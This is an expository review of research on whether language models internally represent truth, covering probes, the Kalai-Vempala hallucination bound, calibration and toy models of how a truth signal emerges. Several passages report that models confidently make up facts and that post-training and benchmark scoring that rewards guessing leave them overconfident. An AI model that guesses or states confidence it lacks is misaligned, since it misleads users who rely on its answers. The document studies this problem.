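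Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to navigation tasks, logic puzzles and games including Othello. They found that models can do well on the existing tests while their implicit world models differ in coherence. The Othello-GPT interventions still show that the model used information about the board, but a model's good predictions don't establish that it has an accurate model of the world. Defenders of language models infer that it does about as readily as sceptics infer the opposite. A signal for truth could fail the coherence condition in the same way.

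### Contact with the world

The other half of the second premise is harder to test with a board game. Even if Othello-GPT has internal states that correspond to 64 squares, we can still ask what makes those states about an Othello board rather than anything else with the same structure.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". In their best-known thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see either island, but it learns to predict the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the people. Then one islander invents a catapult and writes to the other about it. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here because it has never had access to the things the words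 are about.

Goldstein and Levinstein don't have a firm view about what the octopus can represent. They think its states clearly carry information about the catapult if the octopus can predict what the islanders will write about it. It is less clear whether anything inside the octopus mirrors the structure of a catapult or plays a role in producing its replies. They object to the claim that the octopus could never represent a catapult. Scientists infer microscopic objects from what they can observe, and a capable octopus could similarly form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce such messages, which is again prediction through hidden variables. The catapult is also an unusually difficult case, since the octopus has seen hardly any text about it, whereas current models are trained on millions of sentences about most things people discuss.

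Experiments on text-only models give this reply some support. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, along with words for the 1's position. After seeing examples of only north and east, the model could also name positions to the south and west. It could do this even when the grids were rotated so that the usual words no longer fit. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the vectors of Llama 2. Writing about the world evidently preserves much of the world's structure, and models learn it.

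Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that structure alone doesn't determine what a representation is about. If two towns had identical street plans, a map of one would fit the other equally well. This is a serious gap in explaining how a representation can be true. "Lima is in Peru" is true because of where Lima is, and unless "Lima" refers to that city, there is no fact for the sentence to state correctly.

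Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) try to connect a language model's words to the world using externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. People today can refer to Aristotle without having met him because their use of the name goes back through a chain of earlier speakers to Aristotle. On this view, a language model can refer to him too, because it learned the name from the same community. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that text about cats exists because of cats, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model's internal states, though it is longer than the one that runs through a person's eyes.

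Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that this kind of borrowing isn't enough to give a model's outputs meaning. They claim that words used on a particular occasion have a meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone around her naturally takes her to mean the cricket bat, but what she said still seems false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention fixed the meaning of "bat". If she had merely repeated a sentence she overheard, the first speaker's intention would have fixed it, but a sentence that a model has newly generated has no such first speaker. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, since any string of letters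 could have had a different meaning, and only speakers' intentions settle which conventions apply on a given occasion.

The argument depends on the premise that models lack the right intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend it by pointing out that models learn from text alone and have no information about what words refer to, which is close to what they need to show. Other philosophers reject the role the argument gives to intentions. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) cites Pepp's view that it is a mistake to look to intentions for what secures reference, and an article by Attah that disputes both premises of the argument from communicative intention.

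More importantly for the search for a truth signal, their conclusion is about a model's outputs, not its internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the difference with someone who pronounces French sentences phonetically without knowing any French. It is debatable whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them, but the person certainly has beliefs. Similarly, a model could have internal states that distinguish true from false statements even if the text it produces had no meaning of its own.

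Reynolds does not contest any of the arguments that models can refer to things. He argues that even if they are right, a system can refer to things perfectly well and have no way of noticing that it is wrong about them.

Reynolds calls an output "answerable" to a fact if a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. A text-trained model can inherit some answerability from its training text, because scientists and editors corrected many errors before the text reached the model. Where training preserves the effects of those corrections, the output is indirectly answerable to the facts. Live answerability requires a way for a new mismatch to reach the system now. One of Reynolds's examples is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If it comes from a calibrated instrument with logs and later checks, an error can come to light. If a text-only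 model writes the same sentence because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports, no fact about the sample can correct it. The sentence means the same in both cases and may be true in both.

Shanahan's examples support a similar view. He connects the word "belief" with creatures that find something out and adjust what they do in response. A simple chatbot can't go and look when someone asks it whether the pot over there is full of water. He thinks speaking of belief becomes more appropriate as a system gains image input, then tools such as web search or code execution, and eventually a physical or virtual body.

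Many current systems have some of these additions, so the claim that a model has contact only with text is no longer true of them. Reynolds expects each addition to help only with particular errors. Access to documents should help when the model lacks a record, and comparing several of its own answers should help when they are inconsistent. Training on human ratings should make a model more pleasant to talk to before it makes its answers depend more on the facts. He proposes to test these predictions but reports no experiment of his own.

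Reynolds's distinction implies that even if a signal inside a text-only model were accurate about everything well established when training ended, it would still mark "X is the president of Peru" as true after X had left office.

### Indifference to truth

A different version of the argument concerns what language models aim at. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, borrow a concept from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter, in Frankfurt's sense, need not say anything false. He necessarily tries to deceive people about his "enterprise", or what he is up to, according to a passage from Frankfurt's essay quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Hicks and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could count as a bullshitter and argue that language models clearly qualify in at least one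 of them. They prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, because they think it better describes and predicts how these systems behave.

Even if models are indifferent to truth, they may still represent it. An advertising copywriter may not care whether a claim is true but still keep careful track of which claims are false, because false ones can lead to lawsuits. Indifference describes a system's goals, and as the investor example showed, a goal doesn't determine how a system achieves it.

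*Language Without Propositions* (2026), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, argues that language models have no concept of truth. In this they differ from Frankfurt's bullshitter, who understands the standard of truth but ignores it. According to the article, models represent meaning at the level of tokens, but only sentences or propositions can be true or false. It calls this the truth representation problem.

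The article separates this from the truth source problem, which is that nothing in a model's input reliably marks true statements as true. Older training sets, for instance, contained far more sentences calling Pluto the ninth planet than a dwarf planet. The two problems are independent, because a model trained only on true sentences might still be unable to represent them as true, and a model that could represent truth might have learned falsehoods.

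This distinction is useful, and the truth source problem is real, but the evidence for the truth representation problem is weaker. The article relies mainly on hallucinations, especially confident claims that appear nowhere in the training data, and argues that a missing representation of propositions best explains them. But a model could also invent the same false reference because its signal for truth is unreliable on obscure topics, or because it has an accurate signal that has little influence on what it writes.

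The article also argues that reasoning requires a representation of truth. On this view, a model must establish that it is raining before it can conclude from "If it rains, the path will be wet" and "It is raining" that the path will be wet. That seems too strong, because it is enough to treat the premise as given, as a reader of a novel can do to draw the same conclusion about a fictional path.

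As a remedy, the article proposes that designers represent simple propositions directly in a model's basic vectors. But if training already produces a usable signal for truth, getting models to act on it may be more urgent.

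## Likely, true and known: what the model's probabilities express

A language model assigns a probability to everything it might write, so its output is an obvious place to look for a signal of truth. Interpreting these probabilities requires distinguishing three things: how likely people are to write a sentence, how likely the sentence is to be true, and the model's confidence that it knows the answer.

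| Statement | Do people write it? | Is it true? | Can a model trained on ordinary text know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France" | Often | Yes | Yes |
| "Banjul is further north than Lima" | Almost never | Yes | Yes, from the locations of the two cities |
| "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" | Often | No, as far as doctors can tell | Yes, if it also learned from the corrections |
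| "My neighbour was born on 7 March" | Sentences like it, yes | Probably not: the chance is about 1 in 365 | No |

Likelihood also depends on things other than truth, such as length and wording. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a true sentence of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of only about 0.001. Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability between them. If a model answers a question with "Paris" with a probability of 0.5 and "the city of Paris" with a probability of 0.4, the right city has a total probability of 0.9, which is higher than that of either wording.

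*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", so a model that assigns such sentences a high probability is predicting well. But a sentence like this that the model generates from scratch is almost certainly false.

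Likelihood comes closest to truth when a prompt has only one correct continuation. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in" with the prompt "Vänern is". If a model spreads its probability over several countries after the longer prompt, the model hasn't learned which country Vänern is in. A similar spread after "Vänern is" shows only that the sentence could continue in many ways.

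### Popular falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) built the benchmark TruthfulQA to measure how often models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, probably because they are better at predicting text, including text written by people who are mistaken. Lin and colleagues called the resulting errors "imitative falsehoods".

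These results are now mainly of historical interest. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), post-training has made models less likely to repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories. High scores on TruthfulQA have also become hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been online for years and models may have trained on them.

Recent models still have a separate problem with obscure facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 49% correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% correctly.

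### The Is-It-Valid bound

Many false answers to such questions are not misconceptions that a model could have copied. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, which is in the autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

They argue that a base model would make such errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, deciding whether a given text is valid, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. Half the test cases are valid texts from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is a lower limit on how often the model writes something false:

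err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

To illustrate the symbols, suppose there are 100 people, and a text is equally likely to state any one of their birthdays. The training text includes 80 of these birthdays, and the model gives the correct statement of each one a probability of 0.01. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads a total of 0.01 evenly over all 365 dates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
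|---|---|---|
| V | The valid texts | 100 correct birthdays |
| E | The plausible errors | 100 × 364 = 36,400 wrong birthdays |
| err | The probability that the model writes an error | 0.2 × 364/365 ≈ 0.199 |
| err_iiv | The share of Is-It-Valid cases that the classifier gets wrong | 0.10 |
| δ | The gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their share of real text | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |

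Each date for the 20 remaining people has a probability of 0.01/365, or about 0.0000274, which is just below the threshold of 1/36,400, or about 0.0000275. The classifier therefore rejects every statement about them, including their correct birthdays. Those correct birthdays make up 20% of the valid cases and so 10% of all cases. The ratio |V|/|E| is 100/36,400, or about 0.003, so the bound is 2 × 0.10 − 0.003 − 0 = 0.197, slightly below the model's actual error rate of 0.199.

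The general proof works the same way. Valid texts below the threshold make up some share of real text, here 20%. If δ is small, the model also gives about 20% of its probability to texts below the threshold, and since few of those are valid, nearly all of that 20% goes to errors. The proof also covers errors that the classifier wrongly accepts. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, while the test includes each with probability 1/(2|E|), so they add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

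The term δ is a weak measure of calibration, and a model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated. In the example, the model could raise the total probability of the 80 known birthdays from 0.8 to 0.9, which would halve its error rate to about 0.10. But δ would rise to 0.1, and the average cross-entropy loss on new text would rise by about 0.04. A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would make no errors, but it would give the other 20 birthdays a probability of zero, which would make its loss infinite.

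Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which the loss changes when one scales all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. This rate is zero at a minimum of the loss, so training on cross-entropy should leave δ small, as long as the model is flexible enough to scale its probabilities this way.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody knows how many facts are missing from a training text. Kalai and Vempala estimated how much is missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the log. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, the share of statements whose fact appears only once in the text is an estimate of the chance that the next statement will contain a new fact.

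For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues combine this estimate with the Is-It-Valid bound. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of statements in the training text, and sr is the singleton rate, the share of those statements whose fact appears exactly once. |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question c, which is always 364 for birthdays, and "min" means the smallest such number across all questions.

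If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appear once, called the singleton rate, is a share of statements rather than people, so Einstein's birthday counts every time a text mentions it. With a billion statements and δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 19%. With a million statements, the minimum is only about 8%, because a smaller sample makes the estimate less certain. The bound can't be improved much, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate.

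Adding sentences such as "I don't know her birthday" to the training text reduces how often the model gives a date, but it doesn't solve the problem. A model that fits the text will still give dates for strangers as often as the text does. The theorem already allows for any number of "I don't know" sentences and counts them as valid.

The bound explains little about errors on facts that recur or follow rules. Capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most references should appear several times because authors publicise their work. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. So an invented reference, unlike an invented birthday, probably reflects a weakness of the particular model.

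The theory has some empirical support. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which changing the proportion of novel facts in the training set changed the rate of hallucination as Kalai and Vempala had predicted.

Their original bound assumed that no unseen fact is much more probable than the average one. Without that assumption, the bound no longer guarantees any errors once the training text is large enough. *Innovation* (2026) drops the assumption and proves that even then, with high probability, a model that gives some weight to statements outside its training text will produce errors at a comparable rate.

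### What the bound implies about truth

The proof applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to a body of text, whether or not it is a transformer or predicts the next word. The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, uses the term "next-word pretraining", but its main theorem is the same. Any distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, so writing one word at a time makes no difference statistically. The result therefore doesn't support the view that next-word predictors in particular are insensitive to truth.

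It also does not show that all language models must make things up. Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to all others. OpenAI also writes in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that models can abstain when they are uncertain. A model that abstained like this would have a large δ, because it would no longer write what people write.

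The bound also weakens an argument from the previous section. *Language Without Propositions* took confident inventions as evidence that models lack a representation of truth. But a base model with a perfect internal record of which birthdays it had seen would still have to produce dates for everyone else to fit its training text. Kalai and Vempala accept evidence that models can often detect their own hallucinations, and think that even a superintelligent model should hallucinate if its only goal is to predict text accurately.

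### Signals of knowing and not knowing

One way to find out whether a model has such a record is to ask it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true. The probability the model assigns to "True" is called P(True). This value was more useful in larger models, and it improved when a model first saw several of its own attempts at the question. The team also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. This ability carried over partly to new kinds of question, and the predicted probability of success tended to rise when the prompt contained relevant hints.

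Ahdritz and colleagues looked for a similar signal in the internal vectors. They ran the same text through a small model and a much larger one, such as the versions of LLaMA with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Where the small model's prediction of the next token was uncertain and the large model's was confident, they attributed the uncertainty to missing knowledge. Where both predictions were uncertain, they treated the text as open-ended. Linear probes on the small model's vectors distinguished these two kinds of position with an AUROC above 0.9 on Wikipedia articles. Without retraining, the probes scored above 0.8 on other material, such as code.

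A probe could have scored well just by detecting the small model's uncertainty, which is closely correlated with the large model's. The team therefore also trained some probes only on positions where the small model's uncertainty was about equal, and balanced the immediately preceding tokens. The vectors evidently contain information about why the model is uncertain that its output probabilities don't reveal. The large model also lacks many facts, which weakens the design. If neither model has learned a stranger's birthday, the method counts the date as open-ended text.

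Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found more specific signals in Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's vectors down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features were active on names the model had learned facts about, and others on names it hadn't. Steering with an "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline questions about familiar names, and steering with a "known" feature made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones. These features came from the base model, so post-training seems to have used a distinction that already existed.

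Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how the assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions. A group of features that promote declining is active by default. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this group and the model answers that he plays basketball. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger this suppression, so the model answers that it can't identify him. Artificially switching on the "known entity" features made the model claim that Batkin played chess.

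The same mechanism can produce errors without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he didn't write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model didn't know the answer. In terms of the conditions for a belief-like representation, these features accurately track whether a name is familiar, and the model uses them. But the model can recognize a name without knowing the particular fact it was asked for.

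How well such signals work varies greatly between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models received 200 invented microbe names and could answer "NA" if they didn't recognise a species. Overall, they made up an answer in 33.6% of cases. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B.

### Calibration after post-training

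Researchers use "calibration" in two senses. One concerns how well the model's probabilities match the make-up of real text. The δ in the bound measures the mismatch, and post-training has to increase it to stop models inventing birthdays. The other concerns how well a model's confidence in its answers matches how often it is right. Suppose a model declined to guess 20 strangers' birthdays, gave 80 others with 99% confidence, and was right about nearly all of those 80. It would have a large δ, but its answers would be well calibrated, so a model doesn't have to become overconfident in order to abstain.

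The usual measure of calibration for answers is the expected calibration error (ECE). One groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with a confidence of 0.5 and gets 45% of them right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

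OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when models wrote their own answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 2 were all worse calibrated than their base versions. For Olmo 2, whose developers have released the intermediate versions, every type of post-training worsened calibration.

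Tan and colleagues then compared several ways of measuring confidence in the post-trained models' answers. The table shows each method's ECE on TriviaQA (lower is better).

| Post-trained model | Its own average token probability | Its P(True) | Base model's average token probability for the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.248 | 0.031 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.341 | 0.211 | 0.112 |
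| Olmo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.206 | 0.027 |

Asking a post-trained model about its own answer evidently does not reliably fix poor calibration. Across the three models and five sets of questions, P(True) had a lower error than the model's token probabilities in only 7 of 15 comparisons. The base models were also poorly calibrated on Natural Questions, another question set, where their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.23 and 0.32.

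Mathematics may be another exception to the rule that base models are well calibrated. On tests of mathematical reasoning, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found an ECE above 0.3 in every model it calls a base model, mostly because the models were overconfident. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers increased the overconfidence. Base models' token probabilities therefore seem to be a fair guide to correctness on multiple-choice and fairly easy factual questions, but not on all tasks.

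*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier work in which stated confidence, where the model writes down a percentage, does better than token probabilities in some post-trained models. Stated confidence can still be far off. In *BAS* (2026), it typically had an ECE of 60–90% on SimpleQA. Adjusting the stated confidence using a separate set of questions reduced the ECE to a few per cent. This is a limited improvement, because a model that attached its average accuracy to every answer would also have a low ECE. Kalai and Vempala make this point with a weather forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day.

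Part of the overconfidence seems to come from the conversational format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites work in which models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. It also attributes overconfidence to how most benchmarks are scored, as do Kalai and colleagues. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero points, a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points on average. On SimpleQA, this rule ranks OpenAI's o4-mini slightly above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

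Kalai and colleagues also tested prompts that state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more often as the penalty rose. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

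Post-training may affect how a model expresses its confidence more than what its vectors contain. Tan and colleagues fitted a linear map from the last-layer vectors of each post-trained model to those of its base version, without using information about which answers were correct, and then applied the base model's output layer to the result. On TriviaQA, this lowered the ECE from 0.173 to 0.039 for Llama, from 0.341 to 0.139 for Qwen and from 0.212 to 0.031 for Olmo. The post-trained models' vectors therefore still contained much of the information needed for better-calibrated confidence.

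## How predicting text can produce a signal for truth

Someone who writes that the Earth is flat will probably also make other claims that a geologist would reject. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the next one better. Researchers have developed this idea into two hypotheses. Under the persona hypothesis, the benefit comes from differences between sources. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis requires only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones.

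### Reliable and unreliable sources

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed the persona hypothesis in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Internet text comes from many sources, such as newspapers, health agencies and conspiracy sites. No source is right about everything, but reliable ones agree on many facts and often share a style. Joshi and colleagues call a cluster of similar sources a persona. They suggest that a model infers from the text so far which persona probably wrote it, represents that persona in its vectors, and continues the text to match. This would link true statements from unrelated fields, because the same kinds of sources tend to make them.

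They tested the idea on Alpaca, an early assistant model, with the misconception questions of TruthfulQA. Linear probes on the vectors of the question alone predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with up to about 70% accuracy. This is a modest signal, since Alpaca answered only 39% of a set of test questions truthfully, so always predicting "untruthful" would have been right about 61% of the time. Because Alpaca hadn't answered yet, the probes probably detected something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption.

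The team then trained Alpaca further on true answers to about 650 of the questions. On the other 164, which were about unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. A model can't learn about the climate from the fact that blood type doesn't affect personality, so the extra training seems to have changed what kind of source the model imitates. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. But Alpaca may have partly learned to answer "no", which is often right on this benchmark. On 83 misconceptions from another dataset, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

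Joshi and colleagues made a training text out of arithmetic equations so that they could control it completely. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the team picked one at random to count as true. Each equation came after the name of an invented author. In one version, two authors used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time and two others did so at most 20% of the time. In the other, each author was reliable on different operators. Probes were better at predicting whether the model's next answer would be true when the text had a group of authors who were reliable on every operator, even for operators the probes hadn't been fitted on.

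In another test, the training text showed some authors using only three of the four operators. When the text had a reliable group, the model predicted that an author who was reliable on those three would also be reliable on the fourth. Without such a group, it predicted false answers on the fourth operator from the most reliable author, because the most similar author in the training text was wrong about it.

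The model apparently computed both answers before outputting one. Probes on its vector at the equals sign recovered the true answer in 92–100% of cases and the false answer in 79–96%, whichever author the equation belonged to. Control probes for an unrelated operation reached at most 48% and 25%.

The arithmetic experiment also shows a weakness in the hypothesis as an account of truth. With two reliable and two unreliable authors, true and false equations were about equally common, and the researchers chose at random which meaning of an operator counted as true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would not have changed the structure of the text. The model learned to distinguish the two groups of authors, but it could not have learned from the text which group was right.

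### Do falsehoods cluster?

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. This truth co-occurrence hypothesis does not refer to authors or style.

The evidence comes from 2,913 articles in which annotators had marked whether each event definitely happened, definitely didn't happen, or was uncertain. Of the 71,274 events marked as definite either way, 2.09% were marked as not having happened. If these were spread randomly across the articles, about 0.044% of pairs of definite events from the same article would consist of two events that didn't happen. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

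We can learn very little about false statements from this. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who created the *MAVEN-Fact* dataset, told annotators to judge each event from the text alone. In one of their examples, a driver "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" didn't happen, but the sentence may well be true. So it is negated events that cluster in these articles, perhaps because some articles are about failed plans or cancelled meetings.

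The articles are also an odd place to look for falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles, but according to *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), they come from Wikipedia. Even taken at face value, the effect is small. The chance that an event in an article didn't happen is about 2%, and it rises to about 4% if another event in the same article didn't happen.

Still, falsehoods plausibly cluster on the web at large, since a conspiracy site or a bad exam paper contains many. Measuring this would require documents whose statements have been checked for accuracy.

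### A world with one hidden bit

Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy world to find out what a model would learn if the hypothesis were true. Every text in this world has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "France Paris Peru Lima". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x).

A hidden bit T determines how the attributes in each text are chosen. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise T is 0, and both attributes are drawn at random from the full set of A attributes. The text might then be "France Rome Peru Oslo". The model receives the four tokens but not T.

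Consider its prediction of the last attribute, y′. Suppose a model has memorised all the facts but ignores the first pair. The best it can do is to give the correct attribute the probability a and every other attribute the probability b:

a = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A

b = (1 − ρ)/A

Its average loss is then

L(without T) = −a log₂ a − (A − 1) b log₂ b

A model that knows T has no loss when T is 1, because it can predict the correct attribute with certainty. When T is 0, all A attributes are equally likely and the loss is log₂ A. On average, this gives

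L(with T) = (1 − ρ) log₂ A

As the number of attributes grows, a approaches ρ, and the difference between the two losses approaches

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the entropy of T. With many attributes, knowing the bit reduces the loss by exactly the amount of uncertainty about it. The table gives the losses in bits for A = 512, the number of attributes in the team's main experiments. One bit is about 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units used earlier.

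| ρ | Loss without T | Loss with T | Saving | Saving with unlimited attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.49 | 4.50 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.170 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.081 |

The saving is greatest at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.99, where one text in a hundred is false, the saving is only about 0.08 bits, but that is still almost half the loss on the last token.

The model never receives T but can infer it from the first pair. A wrong attribute means that T is 0, and a correct one almost always means that T is 1, because a random draw from 512 attributes is rarely correct. So the model can achieve nearly all of the reduction in prediction loss by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. Judging by the Wikipedia articles, real text offers a much weaker incentive. In those articles, knowing whether one event happened reduces the uncertainty about another by less than 0.001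 bits.

### How cancellation marks a true pair

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a model small enough to read directly. It has a single attention head, which averages equally over all positions so far, and no MLP, so the head has to store the facts that larger models keep mostly in their MLPs. Each token has its own coordinate in the vector, and training sets only the head's value matrix. With 20 facts and ρ = 0.8, the trained head worked as follows:

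1. At the subject "France", it adds the stored answer "Paris" and subtracts "France".
2. At the attribute "Paris", it does the reverse, adding "France" and subtracting "Paris".
3. After "France Paris", these contributions cancel. After "France Rome", they don't, and four terms remain: plus "Paris", minus "France", plus "Italy" and minus "Rome".
4. The vector is therefore longer after a false pair. Normalisation divides the vector by its length, which shrinks all its other contents more after a false pair than after a true one.

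Suppose each contribution has size 1 after averaging, and the third token is "Peru". After a true pair, the head's subtraction of "Peru" cancels the token's own embedding. The vector then contains only a marker for the third position and a score for "Lima", both of size 1, so its length is √2. After a false pair, the four leftover terms increase the length to √6.

| | After "France Paris" | After "France Rome" |
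|---|---|---|
| Length before normalisation | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| Position marker after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Score for "Lima" | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Score for "Paris" | 0 | 0.41 |
| Probability of "Lima" | 0.94 | 0.35 |

The position marker starts out the same in every text, so its size after normalisation reveals whether the first pair was true. A linear probe could simply check whether it exceeds 0.55. The prediction also becomes sharper after a true pair. After a false pair, "Lima" has a lower score and ties with "Paris", the stored answer for the first subject. (The probabilities in the last row apply to a model with 20 facts and the team's scaling of the scores.)

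Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalisation, a linear probe couldn't separate true pairs from false ones in this model. Before normalisation, each vector is the sum of one part from the subject and one from the attribute, so the vectors for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". A linear probe's scores for the two true pairs must then add up to the same number as its scores for the two false pairs, so it can't put both true pairs above its threshold and both false pairs below it.

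### Memorising first

The team also trained one-layer models in which the embeddings and the attention pattern could change too. With 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. It then gave the correct attribute a probability of nearly 1 even in false texts, where this was a mistake. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, a linear probe suddenly became able to separate true from false texts. At about the same time, the model began to give its memorised answer a lower probability after a false pair.

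One would expect this order, because a model can't compare a text with a fact it hasn't stored. The mechanism also resembled the one in the simpler model. The learned embeddings of a subject and its correct attribute were roughly opposite along their main axis of variation, so true pairs averaged to nearly zero. The probe succeeded only after normalisation.

The signal appeared later when a higher share ρ of the texts was true. It still emerged at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1. When every text is true, the first pair doesn't help to predict the last attribute, and the model learns to attend only to the subject directly before that attribute. Information about the first pair then no longer reaches the vector used for the prediction.

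In the simpler model, where the head had to attend to all positions equally, the signal did emerge at ρ = 1, and it worked on false pairs even though the model had never seen one. So a truth signal can in principle emerge from training text without any falsehoods. But a model that can choose what to attend to may keep checking for truth only if its training text contains some falsehoods.

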